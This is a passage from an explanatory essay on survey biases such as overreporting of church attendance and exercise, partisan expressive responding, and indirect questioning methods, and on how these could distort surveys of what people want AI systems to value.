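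Brenner tested the identity explanation with the Canadian data, using a question about how important people's religious or spiritual beliefs were to the way they lived. He compared "overreporters", who claimed weekly attendance but had no service in their diary, with two other groups. If identity causes the exaggeration, overreporters should care about religion much more than people who admit to not going every week, and about as much as people who claim weekly attendance and have a service in their diary, a pattern that ordinary forgetfulness would not produce.

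The first comparison covered people with no service in their diary. Those who called their beliefs very important had 67 times the odds of overreporting of those who called them not very or not at all important. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so odds of 3 mean a 75% chance.) The figure is so large partly because people who don't care about religion almost never claim to attend weekly.

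Overreporters and confirmed attenders did not differ significantly in how important they considered religion, which also fits the identity explanation, but this evidence is much weaker. Very few people who claimed weekly attendance considered religion unimportant, so the estimate was too imprecise to rule out even a large difference. An interviewer was also on the line throughout, and devout people may be especially keen to seem devout to others. Brenner concludes only that overreporting is "at least associated with" the importance of religious identity.

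### A test with exercise

To separate the two explanations more clearly, researchers needed a private survey about an activity that people approve of and that leaves good records. Brenner and DeLamater (2016), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Survey Self-Reports?*, studied exercise. In February 2014 they invited a random sample of 1,200 students at an American university to complete an online survey about daily life, which included a few questions about working out. For the next five days, the students sent a text message each time they began a new activity. At the end, 285 of them let the researchers see when they had scanned their cards to enter the university's gyms.

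In the survey, students reported using the university's gyms on an average of 1.74 of the previous seven days. The entry records for those days showed 1.08, so the students had overstated their visits by about 60%. They had no interviewer to impress and only a week to remember. A research assistant had watched people enter the gyms and found that all of them scanned a card and went on to exercise, so the records probably missed very little.

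The text messages were much more accurate. Students texted an average of 0.92 days at the gym over the five days, and the records showed 0.85. This suggests the texts can also be used to check survey answers about exercise elsewhere, such as running outdoors, for which there were no records. Students reported an average of 2.78 days of exercise of any kind in the seven-day survey, but only 1.14 in five days of texts. At the same daily rate, the texts would come to about 1.6 days a week, so the survey figure is about 75% higher.

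Brenner and DeLamater then compared how students rated the importance of exercise to them, on a scale from 0 to 10. Students who falsely said they had been to the gym gave higher ratings than those who admitted not going. Overreporters as a whole rated exercise about as highly as students who had reported their visits correctly. The researchers used a test designed to show that two groups are similar, which is stronger evidence than the Canadian study's failure to find a difference. So overreporting occurred in private and was more common among people who valued the activity, as the identity explanation predicts.

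The study doesn't rule out other causes. A student who normally goes three times a week may have reported her usual number after a week in which she went once, and people who care about exercise are likely to have stronger habits. Some students may also have been thinking of the researchers who would read their answers. Because the study didn't compare the web survey with an interview, it can't show how much an interviewer would have added to the exaggeration.

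Brenner and DeLamater also tested the effect of naming the subject by telling a random half of the students that the researchers were especially interested in physical fitness. Among students who cared little about exercise, those who were told were more likely to report exercising in their texts. At the lowest level of importance, the estimated chance of exercising at all during the five days was nearly 25% for those who were told and close to zero for those who weren't. Brenner and DeLamater had expected students who cared a lot about exercise to change most. They interpret the result as a change in what the students did, so knowing what a researcher is looking for may affect people's behaviour as well as their answers.

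### Can a survey with inflated answers still be useful?

An exaggerated average doesn't necessarily spoil comparisons between groups. Suppose 20% of younger people and 30% of older people attend church, and a survey inflates both figures by half. It will report 30% and 45%, but it will still correctly show that older people are one and a half times as likely to attend.

Brenner (2012), in *Investigating the Effect of Bias in Survey Measures of Church Attendance*, checked whether real surveys behave like this, again with data from 14 countries and four decades. He estimated how attendance varied with demographic characteristics, first from survey answers and then from time diaries. Both methods showed strong relationships, and the estimates did not differ significantly or consistently between them. Surveys in North America therefore overstated attendance but showed fairly accurately which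 demographic groups attended more.

Comparing groups by their survey answers works only if the groups exaggerate to a similar degree. Countries exaggerate to different degrees, so surveys made the United States look more exceptional than it was. In the diaries, American attendance was similar to that in a number of European countries. Among Canadians who claimed weekly attendance, the odds of having no service in their diary were nearly four times as high for Catholics as for Protestants, although Saturday Mass may account for part of the difference. Surveys are most likely to mislead when they compare people who care a great deal about religion with people who don't. Caring about religion is closely linked to overreporting, so a survey will tend to exaggerate how much more often devout people attend.

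## Do the same biases affect what people say they want from AI?

Researchers can check someone's claim to have gone to church against a diary, but they can't check a stated wish about AI against a record in the same way. They can therefore use the research on religion as a guide to which biases to look for in surveys about AI, but they can't simply copy its method.

People can still overreport a value here by claiming to give it more weight than they do. Suppose a man rates accuracy at 95 and friendliness at 60, but keeps picking the friendlier of two replies even when he can see that it contains mistakes. His ratings overstate how much accuracy matters to him compared with friendliness, at least when he is choosing a reply. We can't easily tell by how much, because the ratings don't show how much friendliness he would give up for more accuracy. Researchers can express exaggerated attendance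 in percentage points, but with AI values they may only be able to show that ratings change with the conditions, such as whether an interviewer is present, and then argue about which conditions produce more candid answers.

The socially approved answer is also less obvious for questions about AI. Americans who misreport their churchgoing nearly always overstate it. Most people would approve of wanting an accurate chatbot, but someone who wants a chatbot for company may expect disapproval, and someone who wants fewer restrictions may expect some friends to approve and others to disapprove. Social pressure can also lead people to understate what they do. *Underreporting of AI use*, a survey of 338 university students, suggests that students play down how much they use AI, though KQED points out that they may instead overestimate how much their classmates use it.

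### What each bias would look like

The predictions of impression management and identity expression for religion also apply to AI. If people rate safety or fairness highly to impress an interviewer, their ratings should fall when they answer alone. If someone rates honesty in a chatbot highly to express her own honesty, her rating should stay high in private. It should also be higher than the rating of someone who makes the same choices between replies but cares less about being honest.

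Expressive responding means showing support for a side, usually a political one, by giving an answer one does not fully believe. It overlaps with the other two biases because people may do it for an audience or for their own satisfaction. But it leads to a separate prediction, that the answers of different parties' supporters should differ less when people have a reason to answer accurately, such as money.

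| Bias | Prediction for surveys about AI | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Impression management | Approved values get higher ratings when an interviewer is present | Interviewers raise reported religious attendance; no known test on AI values |
| Identity expression | People who care about the matching identity give higher ratings than their choices would suggest, even in private | Ratings differ between groups, but no known study compares ratings, choices and identity |
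| Expressive responding | Party gaps shrink when researchers pay for accuracy | Payment shrinks gaps on political facts; no known test on AI values |

No published study appears to have applied the tests from religion research to questions about what AI systems should value, so the existing evidence on all three biases is indirect. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) warns that social desirability may have made participants more negative about algorithms that the survey described as discriminatory. It does not test for this bias, but suggests that later studies could observe how people interact with algorithms. Dreksler and colleagues found that research on public opinion about AI makes too little use of validated measures, meaning questions that researchers have already tested.

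### Are the high ratings a sign of bias?

PRISM's very high ratings for helpfulness and factuality are what one would expect from people who exaggerate, but also from honest people, since hardly anyone has a reason to want an unhelpful or inaccurate chatbot. Many people who approve of going to church every week don't go, because it takes up a good part of every Sunday, whereas approving of accuracy on a rating scale takes almost no effort.

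Comparing the values with each other is slightly more informative. If people were mainly trying to look good, they should rate morally admirable values higher than practical ones. But PRISM's participants rated fluency, a practical value, higher on average than safety. In Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's surveys, the most idealistic item, about encouraging positive social values, came last in both Germany and the United States. Respondents seem to have been thinking more about what they wanted from a product than about appearing virtuous. However, they may not think it admirable for a machine to promote social values, in which case a low rating would be the socially approved answer.

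Another result from the same two surveys may reflect a habit of giving high marks to anything that sounds good. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had expected strong supporters of free speech to be more critical of efforts to reduce bias in AI output. Instead, each extra point of support for free speech, on a seven-point scale, went with 0.06 points more support for reducing bias, 0.08 more for safety and 0.18 more for accuracy. The researchers suggest that people don't think AI output deserves the same protection as human speech. But respondents who strongly agree with one appealing statement may also tend to agree with others. This simpler explanation fits the fact that the only item with no significant link to support for free speech, encouraging social values, was also the least popular. However, supporters of free speech also had the most reason to distrust that item, which could explain the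 missing link instead.

Very high ratings also make bias harder to detect. Someone who would privately rate accuracy 97 out of 100 can add only three points to impress an interviewer. If an experiment found no effect on accuracy ratings, the reason might be only that they were already close to the maximum. Items rated nearer the middle of the scale, such as PRISM's "reflects my values", would make a better test.

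### Would people answer an interviewer differently?

Pew's 2014 experiment, which randomly assigned people to answer by telephone or online, would be easy to repeat with questions about AI. Some AI polls use both methods, but without random assignment. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) presents a poll of 2,140 American adults, some of whom answered online and others by telephone, but it gives only combined results. Even separate results would be hard to interpret, because people who answer by telephone are probably older and less used to computers than those who answer online, so they may want different things from AI for reasons unrelated to the interviewer.

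Anthropic's interviews with its users raise a newer version of the problem, because the interviewer was Claude, the product many of them were describing. Some users may have been polite to it, as they would be to a person, while others may have been more candid than they would be with a human. Anthropic could have measured how the answers differed by giving a random group of users the same questions on a plain form.

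Removing the interviewer may do little to reduce answers that people give for their own satisfaction. Graham and Huber (2022), in *The Expressive Value of Answering Survey Questions*, let survey participants choose whether to answer additional questions. They concluded that most people get some expressive benefit from answering, especially when a question is easy to connect to party politics. Expressive responding seemed to come more from internal motives than from a wish to be heard by others. If the same is true of questions about AI, an anonymous web survey would not prevent expressive responding.

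### Is wanting certain AI part of who people are?

Respondents could express several kinds of identity when they describe the AI they want. Some are general, such as being an honest or fair person. Others concern AI itself, such as being proud of using it or of refusing to.

Users and non-users have different opinions of AI. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer 2026 survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative effect on the United States over ten years, compared with 29% of heavy users. In the spring, 72% of heavy users had expected it to benefit medical research, compared with 31% of non-users. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found that the values people want from AI also vary with how much they use it. Each extra point on a seven-point scale of AI use was associated with 0.21 points more support for having AI encourage positive social values.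 If the relationship is linear, someone who uses AI "very often" would rate this about 1.3 points higher than an otherwise similar person who never does.

Ordinary experience, rather than identity, could explain these differences. People who find AI useful use it more, and people who use it often learn what it does well. Many non-users may not need it. The two groups also largely agree about regulation, with 71% of non-users and 63% of heavy users telling Annenberg that the government has done too little. The gap would probably be wider if using or refusing AI had become a strong identity with its own politics.

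Jiaqian Wang's conference abstract *Defending Human Identity* (2026), which summarises ten studies, offers more direct evidence that identity affects what people say about AI. The belief that humans lose whenever AI gains made AI seem more of a threat to human identity, and people responded by denying that AI was competent or refusing to identify with it. The effect was stronger when AI outperformed people and for tasks that people and AI both do, and weaker for dangerous tasks. A novelist who says that chatbots should never write fiction might be defending the standing of novelists more than describing the software he wants. But he may also sincerely want people to write the novels, since protecting an identity can be a reason for a preference as well as a source of error in reporting it.

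Gender may also influence answers. After allowing for other characteristics, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found that women rated safety 0.51 points higher than men did, and reducing bias 0.34 points higher. Both differences were about 0.4 points larger in the United States than in Germany. The researchers attribute the differences to women's greater exposure to harm online, such as harassment. But the averages could also reflect an expectation that women show more concern for others, which could raise women's ratings even if women and men would choose the same AI.

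The same difficulty affects any study that only correlates ratings with identity. People who care about honesty are likely to want honest chatbots, so a correlation between the two isn't evidence of exaggeration. Brenner could distinguish exaggerated from real religious attendance because he had time diaries, but research on AI values has lacked an equivalent.

Two experiments registered in 2026 may help answer this question, though neither registration includes results. Siyu Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, plans to ask some participants to think about their economic identity, others about their cultural identity, and a third group about neither. Participants will then give opinions about AI and divide donations between organisations that deal with its economic or cultural consequences. If thinking about identity changes people's opinions but not their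 donations, this would suggest that some of the change was only in what they said. *An Identity Approach to Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence* (2026), due to run until the end of the year, investigates whether people's tendency to favour their own group extends to machines.

### Does party politics distort the answers?

American Democrats and Republicans differ on some questions about AI and agree on others. AP-NORC found in September 2026 that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. But similar shares of each party said the government should give high priority to keeping AI under human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation. They disagreed more about limiting environmental harm and competing with other countries. In Annenberg's spring survey, 57% of each party expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research.

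Those questions are about policy and the effects of AI. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's surveys come closer to how a system should behave, and politics also predicted those answers. In both countries, people on the left supported accuracy, safety and reducing bias more than people on the right did. Supporters of the Democrats and the German Greens gave higher ratings than their ideology alone would explain, which the researchers think reflects what those parties' leaders say.

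The results were different for the item about encouraging "positive societal values". Ideology did not significantly predict support for it overall, but the relationship differed between the countries. With party and other characteristics held constant, the change in support for each step towards the conservative end of the scale was 0.15 points more positive in the United States than in Germany. One possible reason is that American conservatives took "positive societal values" to mean their own. If so, a liberal and a conservative could give the item the same high rating while wanting quite different things from a chatbot.

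*New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of about 6,000 Americans and Canadians by Sophie Borwein and colleagues, in which beliefs about AI's economic effects also tended to follow existing political preferences. The researchers sorted respondents into four groups according to these beliefs. People who saw AI as a threat favoured policies to delay or stop job losses, and more optimistic people favoured help for workers, such as retraining.

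This pattern isn't universal. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of seven countries, found that ideology did not predict whether people thought AI needed regulation. People who considered AI risky, or who knew more about it, were more likely to think it needed regulation. The estimate combines all seven countries, so it could hide a political divide in one of them.

The wording of the question may explain part of the contrast. The seven-country study asked whether "AI requires regulation". Annenberg asked Americans whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate it, and 80% of Democrats but only 58% of Republicans chose "too little". With a Republican president in office, some Democrats may have used the question to criticise his government. But this can't explain everything, because AP-NORC's question about the speed of AI development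 didn't mention the government, and the gap between the parties was also 22 percentage points.

### Paying people to be accurate

Political scientists have tested for expressive responding mainly with factual questions. They typically ask Democrats and Republicans a question such as whether unemployment has risen, and offer a random half of them money for a correct answer. If the parties' answers are closer in the paid group, some of the gap in the unpaid group came from how people answered. John Bullock and colleagues (2015) called such deliberate misreporting "partisan cheerleading". They argued that payment makes an honest answer worth more to people than the pleasure of supporting their party.

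Graham (2026), in *Partisan Expressive Responding*, reanalysed 44 American studies of this and similar methods, with about 71,000 respondents. On a scale from the most Democratic answer to the most Republican, the parties' average answers were normally about 19% of the scale apart. Treatments designed to reduce expressive responding cut this gap to about 14%. Paying respondents for correct answers worked better than most other methods, reducing the gap by about a third.

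A smaller gap doesn't prove that the unpaid respondents were lying. Payment may make people think harder, so that a Republican who dislikes a Democratic president also remembers that his sister found a job easily. It may also lead people to look up the answer or guess what the researchers believe. Bullock and colleagues found that paying people was no more effective than asking them to be honest. Other experiments give clearer evidence of misreporting. When researchers showed people photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's and Donald Trump's inaugurations, about 15% of Republicans said the visibly smaller Trump crowd was larger, compared with 4% of Democrats.

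Other research has found little or no expressive responding. Berinsky (2017), in *Telling the truth about believing the lies?*, concluded that it was limited even for political rumours, such as the false claim among Republicans that Obama is a Muslim. In an experiment after a Trump election victory, Graham himself paid people for correct economic predictions, whose answers nobody could look up, and found no evidence that they had been exaggerating their expectations (PsyPost, *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*).

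In *Expressive Survey Responding*, Malka and Adelman (2022) question whether researchers should try to remove these motives at all. They argue, in a passage that Graham quotes, that the motives behind expressive answers also strongly influence political behaviour. A voter who exaggerates her opposition to AI to support her party may vote for restrictions on it anyway. Graham objects that people who don't believe something shouldn't count as believers just because they act like them. For surveys about AI, whether to remove these motives depends largely on who is using the answers. A politician may want to know what this voter will support in public, while a developer deciding how a chatbot should reply to her needs to know what she would like it to do.

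Expressive responding accounts for roughly a quarter of the gap in the studies Graham reanalysed. If the same were true of AI regulation, the 22-point gap would shrink to between 16 and 17 points, so most of the disagreement would remain. This is only an illustration, because those studies concerned beliefs about facts, and researchers can't pay people for correct answers when the question is what they want. Payment could work for predictions about AI, such as whether unemployment will rise by a certain date.

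Overreporting of church attendance is closely linked to how much people care about religion, but Graham found no clear sign that strong partisans did more expressive responding than people who merely lean towards a party. Expressive responding about politics may therefore have different causes from overreporting of church attendance, and evidence of one in AI surveys wouldn't establish the other.

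### A study that could test all three

Researchers could build a substitute for the time diary by giving volunteers a chatbot for everyday tasks. It would occasionally offer two replies that differed in accuracy, warmth or caution, and the user would choose one to continue with. After enough choices, the researchers could estimate how much weight each person gave to accuracy. They should avoid naming the values beforehand, because some students in Brenner and DeLamater's exercise study seem to have changed their behaviour when they knew what the researchers were interested in.

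A month earlier, the volunteers would have answered questions about themselves, including how important it was to them to be an honest person. At the end, they would rate the importance of accuracy in a chatbot, with a random half speaking to an interviewer and the other half answering alone. The researchers could then fit this equation:

rating = *a* + *b* × weight in choices + *c* × importance of honesty + *d* × interviewer

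The last term is 1 for people who spoke to an interviewer and 0 for everyone else, so a positive *d* would be evidence of impression management. Identity expression predicts a positive *c*, which would mean that, among people whose choices gave accuracy the same weight, those who cared more about being honest rated accuracy higher.

The estimate of *c* could be misleading if the researchers observed only a few choices from each person, since they would measure the weights badly. People who care about honesty might then appear to exaggerate even if they do value accuracy more, because the choices failed to show it. The researchers could reduce this problem by collecting many choices from each person, or by estimating the weights twice from separate sets of choices to see how closely the two estimates agree.

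The interviewer comparison would need about 460 people in each half of the sample to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point effect at the usual 5% significance level, if ratings varied as much as PRISM's did for factuality. PRISM's safety ratings varied more, so the same test for safety would need about 1,100 people in each half.

Another check uses what Graham calls the "unasked question". Diners who hated the food may also rate the service poorly, unless the form asks about the food too. Similarly, the researchers could ask some volunteers how much they value honesty in themselves just before they rate chatbots. If these volunteers gave chatbots lower ratings than the others did, some of the others were probably using the chatbot question to describe themselves. But the extra question might also raise ratings by reminding people of their principles, so finding no difference would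 be hard to interpret.

Instead of paying respondents, the researchers could test for expressive responding by telling a random group that their answers would determine how their own chatbot behaved for the next month, and then keeping that promise. If Democrats and Republicans differed less in this group than in a group whose answers had no effect, some of the usual gap between them was probably expressive.

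## Can indirect questions get more candid answers?

Indirect questions can help people answer candidly when they worry about what others will think. But they require very large samples, and careless answers can make it look as if people are hiding views when they aren't. Researchers developed these methods for subjects such as drug use and prejudice. No published list experiment appears to have asked the public how AI systems should behave, so the evidence comes from other subjects and from studies of how people use AI.

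### Hiding an answer in a list

In a list experiment, people report only how many statements they agree with, and just one random half of the sample sees the sensitive one. The estimate is a simple subtraction:

support = average count with the extra statement − average count without it

In an invented example, 1,000 people see four harmless statements and another 1,000 see those four plus "AI should correct users who are wrong". Each person reports only how many statements they agree with. The averages are 2.10 and 2.75, and the difference of 0.65 means that estimated support for the added statement is 65%. When all 2,000 people are asked about it directly, 80% agree. The 15-point gap suggests that some people claim to want correction because it sounds admirable.

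This reading assumes that the extra statement doesn't change how people respond to the other four, and that people count honestly. Someone who agrees with all five statements has a reason to report a lower number, because a count of five reveals that she agrees with the extra one. Researchers therefore try to include some harmless statements that most people accept and some that most people reject.

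The method is also imprecise. If the counts in each group have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the estimate is

√(1/1,000 + 1/1,000) ≈ 0.045

or 4.5 percentage points. For the direct question it is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 2,000), or about 0.9 points. Only half the sample sees the sensitive statement in the list, and their opinion of it is mixed up with their opinions of the others. The researchers would need 50,000 people to make the list as precise as the direct question is with 2,000.

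The gap between the two estimates has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so it has to reach about 9 points to be statistically significant. A gap of 15 points is well above that. But if the true bias were 5 points, with 75% of people really wanting correction, the study would have only about a one in five chance of finding a significant gap, and the researchers might wrongly conclude that everyone had been candid. They would need about 13,000 people for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point bias.

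Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) made similar calculations in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, using typical values from real list experiments. With 1,000 people in total, the bias must exceed 16 points before a study has an 80% chance of detecting it. But according to the corrected figures in *Errata on Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*, a list experiment with 2,000 people tends to come closer to the truth than a direct question once the direct question's bias exceeds 3.9 points. So a list experiment of that size could give a slightly better estimate than a question with a 5-point bias, even though the researchers couldn't show that the question was biased.

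Comparing groups takes even more people. In a list experiment with 2,000 people, researchers can reliably detect a difference in support between two groups only if it is more than 20 points. A double list experiment, in which everyone answers two lists but sees the sensitive statement in only one, improves precision about as much as doubling the sample.

### Hiding an answer with a coin

In randomised response, which dates from 1965, chance provides the cover. Each respondent privately tosses a coin, answers truthfully if it lands heads, and says "yes" whatever the truth if it lands tails. The researcher can then calculate

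support = 2 × (share who say yes) − 1

In one method, respondents privately flip a coin and are told to say yes if it lands heads and to answer truthfully if it lands tails. If 60% say yes to "I would like a chatbot to flatter me", about 50% did so because of the coin. The other 10% come from the half who were told to answer truthfully, so an estimated 20% of people want flattery. Nobody can tell whether a particular respondent said yes because of the coin or because they want to be flattered.

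The method works only if people follow the instructions, and someone who dislikes flattery may refuse to say that she wants it just because a coin landed tails. People may also doubt that it protects them. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which over 79% of participants said they completely understood the instructions, but fewer than 23% trusted the method to keep them fully anonymous. The elaborate secrecy can also make a question seem more sensitive, which is a particular risk with a subject as ordinary as chatbots.

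The crosswise model does without the coin. The respondent sees two statements, such as "I would like a chatbot to flatter me" and "My mother was born in January, February or March", and says only whether her answers to them are the same or different. If *S* is the share who say "the same" and *p* is the share of people whose mothers were born in those months, then

support = (*S* + *p* − 1) / (2*p* − 1)

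With *p* at 25% and *S* at 65%, support is again 20%. The formula assumes that a person's taste for flattery is unrelated to their mother's birthday, and that everyone read the question properly.

Careless answers can distort the result. People who click at random say "the same" half the time, which the formula turns into 50% support. Suppose 5% of people want flattery and a fifth of the sample clicks at random. The estimate will be 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 50%, or 14%. If 5% had admitted it when asked directly, the researchers might wrongly conclude that most people who want flattery were hiding it. Bursztyn and colleagues cite several studies, including one by Höglinger and Diekmann (2017), in which the complexity of such methods caused errors that could raise or lower an estimate.

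When a value is popular, careless answers can look like overreporting instead. In the invented list experiment, suppose that 80% of people really did want AI to correct users, but 19% of respondents gave the same middling number whichever list they saw. The estimate would fall to 65%, which would explain the whole gap without anyone exaggerating. Researchers could check for this by giving another group an extra statement that nearly everyone accepts. The average count should rise by almost 1, and a smaller rise would suggest that some people weren't counting. *Hidden Topics* (Chupilkin, 2026) used a plainly false statement for a similar purpose in list experiments on AI models rather than people.

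### How much do people usually hide?

Blair and colleagues collected list experiments from 1984 to 2017 and compared 264 of them with direct questions on the same subjects. Where researchers had expected people to understate something, the direct answers were an average of 3.5 percentage points lower than the list estimates. Where they had expected exaggeration, the direct answers were an average of 12 points higher. But 21 of the 68 studies in that second group were about support for authoritarian regimes, where an unwelcome answer could be dangerous and the average gap was 14 points. For voter turnout, the average gap was 7 points, and the margin of error included zero. For prejudice about race, religion and sexual orientation, Blair and colleagues were surprised to find almost no sign that people were hiding their views.

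These averages depend on the list estimates being right. Bursztyn and colleagues found only two studies that had checked list experiments against individual records, and the list did worse than a direct question in both. In a study of tax evasion by Ugandan firms, the false positive rate was about 18% with the list and 5% with a direct question. In a study of voter turnout, some respondents seem to have given a plausible number without really counting.

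Blair and colleagues also describe when to expect this kind of bias. Respondents must have in mind someone who might judge them, believe that this person could learn their answer, think they know which answer the person prefers, and expect some harm from giving a different one. Few of these conditions seem likely to hold when someone fills in an anonymous web form about whether chatbots should be accurate. Bias from worrying about other people's judgment is therefore probably small for most AI values, and may well be too small for a list experiment of ordinary size to detect. It could be larger for questions about sexual or romantic chatbots.

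A list experiment and a direct question can give the same overall figure even when many people misreport their views. Someone whose friends distrust AI companies may overstate his support for strict limits on chatbots, while someone whose friends complain about censorship may understate hers. If these errors are equally common, they cancel out in the average. Detecting them would require comparing groups, which is what list experiments do worst.

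### What have these methods found about AI use?

The clearest sign of concealment comes from a study of cheating. In *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, Nguyen and Goto (2024) surveyed Vietnamese undergraduates and found almost three times as much cheating with AI through a list experiment as through direct questions. Students could face real consequences for admitting to cheating, so a list experiment should help here.

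A newer study found much less difference. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, surveyed 2,500 people who take part in research through Prolific, the website PRISM also used. When asked directly, 11.3% said they had used AI to help complete a study. A double list experiment put the figure at 14.2%, not a statistically significant difference. The margin of error on the list estimate ran from 9.7% to 18.7%, so the study could easily have missed a moderate amount of concealment.

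The same researchers also had chat histories from 408 other Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly, and 68.4% of those workers had used it on a study at some point. About 63% of the survey sample used ChatGPT that often. If they behaved like the 408, about 43% of the whole sample would have used it on a study, three times the list estimate.

Some respondents may have been unwilling to count the statement even in a list, but others may have forgotten using AI, since only 1% of the 408 workers' submissions involved it, or may not have thought of one quick query as "help". The workers had also made more than 1,700 submissions each on average, and a single error by the software that classified their chats could count someone who had never used AI as a user. Whatever the reason, a list and a direct question can give similar results that are both far from another measure.

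Another way to avoid a personal admission is to ask people about others. Surveys of how many people use AI can disagree by up to 40 percentage points within the same setting, so Yier Ling, Alex Kale and Alex Imas tried this method in *Underreporting of AI use*. About 60% of the students they surveyed said they used AI, but the students put the figure for their peers at about 90%. If the sample was typical and everyone answered accurately, the two figures should have been about the same. The researchers read the students' explanations for the gap and concluded that social desirability was a key cause.

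This method assumes that people know what their peers do, or that their guesses reveal their own habits, and neither may be true of these students. The gap could also be reversed in other settings. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, the interviewer suggests that employees might overreport their AI use if their employers want them to use it, and Imas agrees that context matters.

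Indirect questions also can't reveal what respondents don't recognise in themselves. Igor Chirikov and colleagues used an indirect method in a survey of more than 95,000 American students in spring 2024 and found that at least 9% of those who used AI had cheated with it. Chirikov told UC Berkeley's Maya Kapoor that the figure was conservative because students first had to realise that what they were doing wasn't allowed.

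Asking people about others' views would be even harder for AI values. A student may have seen her friends use ChatGPT, but she probably hasn't heard them say how much accuracy they would give up for a kinder reply. Bursztyn and colleagues describe a variation that could help. Researchers ask some people how many others "would say that they agree" with a statement, and ask the rest how many "would truly agree". If the second figure is much lower, respondents at least believe that other people exaggerate their agreement.

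### Would people accept an AI driver's decision?

*Is Society Ready for A.I. Ethical Decision Making?* (Caro-Burnett and Kaneko, 2021) comes closer to the question of how AI should behave. It describes an experiment with 529 people, mostly students at universities in seven countries. Participants read about a car that could not avoid hitting one of two groups of people, and whose driver had already chosen which to hit. Some were told the driver was human and others that it was an AI. They then rated the decision from one to five stars. Caro-Burnett and Kaneko call this method indirect because a bias against AI would show up as lower ratings for the same decisions, without anyone having to give an opinion of AI in general.

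They found no such bias. Participants rated the AI driver's decisions 0.10 stars higher than the human driver's, but the difference was not statistically significant. Each participant also rated a general statement, such as "It is acceptable that autonomous cars are allowed to make ethical decisions". Statements about autonomous cars scored 0.66 stars lower than those about experienced human drivers.

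To find out why, the researchers had varied the wording. For the plain statement, the gap was 0.80 stars. Adding "Regardless of what society may think, according to your personal opinion" cut it by 0.419 stars, to about 0.38. Telling people to answer "according to society" hardly changed it, widening it by only 0.019. Caro-Burnett and Kaneko treated each answer to the plain statement as a mixture:

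answer = (1 − λ) × own view + λ × society's view

The estimated weight on society's view, λ, was 0.419 / (0.419 + 0.019), or about 0.96. People seem to have answered the plain statement almost entirely as a question about what society accepts.

This isn't necessarily social desirability bias. "Acceptable" can mean acceptable to people in general, so the participants may have been answering the question as they understood it. The calculation also used a single average for all the statements about human drivers. If the words "your personal opinion" lead people to rate any driver more generously, some of the 0.419 is unrelated to AI. The personal version still left a gap of more than a third of a star.

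The two methods also measured different things. Someone can approve of a particular decision to save three people instead of one and still object to letting machines make such decisions, so the general statement may have revealed a real objection that the star ratings could not show. The study's most practical lesson for surveys of AI values is that a few words about whose opinion the researchers want can change the answer considerably.

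### Choosing between whole systems

A conjoint experiment asks people to choose between options that differ in several ways at once. In a study of AI values, each respondent might see two imaginary chatbots. One corrects the user's mistakes, has a blunt tone and costs $10 a month, while the other lets mistakes pass, is friendly and costs $5. The researchers set each feature at random and collect many choices. The effect of correcting mistakes is then

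effect = share of correcting chatbots chosen − share of non-correcting chatbots chosen

If people choose 56% of the chatbots that correct mistakes and 44% of those that don't, the effect of correcting mistakes is 12 percentage points. Because the other features vary at random, they balance out across the two groups.

In a conjoint experiment, people can choose the friendlier chatbot without saying that accuracy matters less to them, since they might have picked it for its price. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* gives the example of people with sexist attitudes who would not openly say they prefer male immigrants but may feel comfortable choosing a man's profile. A conjoint experiment also shows which features people would give up to get others.

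However, the result can differ from a majority vote. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 40% of people always choose a chatbot that flatters them. The other 60% dislike flattery but care more about price, so they avoid it only when both chatbots cost the same, which happens half the time. When just one of the two chatbots flatters, the first group always picks it, and the second group picks it when it is cheaper, a quarter of the time. Overall, people choose the flatterer 55% of the time, even though most of them dislike flattery. The method also assumes that people would choose real chatbots the same way they choose imaginary ones.

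The closest existing study of AI values used a simpler kind of forced choice. In *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026) gave 1,649 American adults ten scenarios, each a choice between two of five values. In one, after a bad day at work, a user with little savings wants help resigning immediately. The AI can first go through the financial consequences, or respect the user's decision and write the letter. Each option came with a stated drawback or risk, such as the user feeling "lectured rather than helped".

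Safety was the top value for 32.6% of participants, followed by honesty (22.6%), autonomy (19.2%), helpfulness (18.1%) and equity (7.6%), but in PRISM's ratings helpfulness had the highest average. The difference may partly be due to the scenarios. In the resignation example, going through the finances counts as "helpfulness" and writing the letter as "autonomy", but many people would call writing the letter the helpful choice. Each pair of values had only one scenario, so Mitic and colleagues can't fully separate what people think of a value from what they think of a particular story. A full conjoint experiment would vary the stories as well.

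### Rewarding candour

Researchers can't pay people for correct answers about their own wishes, but a scheme called the Bayesian Truth Serum tries to reward honesty without knowing the truth. Respondents give their own answer and also predict how others will answer. An answer then earns a bonus if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

score = ln(actual share / predicted share)

Suppose 30% of people say they want a chatbot to flatter them, but the typical prediction was 15%. Each person who said yes scores ln(0.30/0.15), or about 0.69, and each person who said no scores ln(0.70/0.85), or about −0.19. The scheme relies on people's tendency to see their own view as more common than others think it is. A person who likes flattery should expect many others to secretly like it too, and so expect an honest answer to score well.

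Hardly any respondents would work this out, so most would have to trust the researchers that honest answers earn more. The reasoning also assumes that other people are answering honestly. Bursztyn and colleagues warn that complicated payments can confuse people and make their answers less truthful, and that money may not matter much when a question touches their identity.

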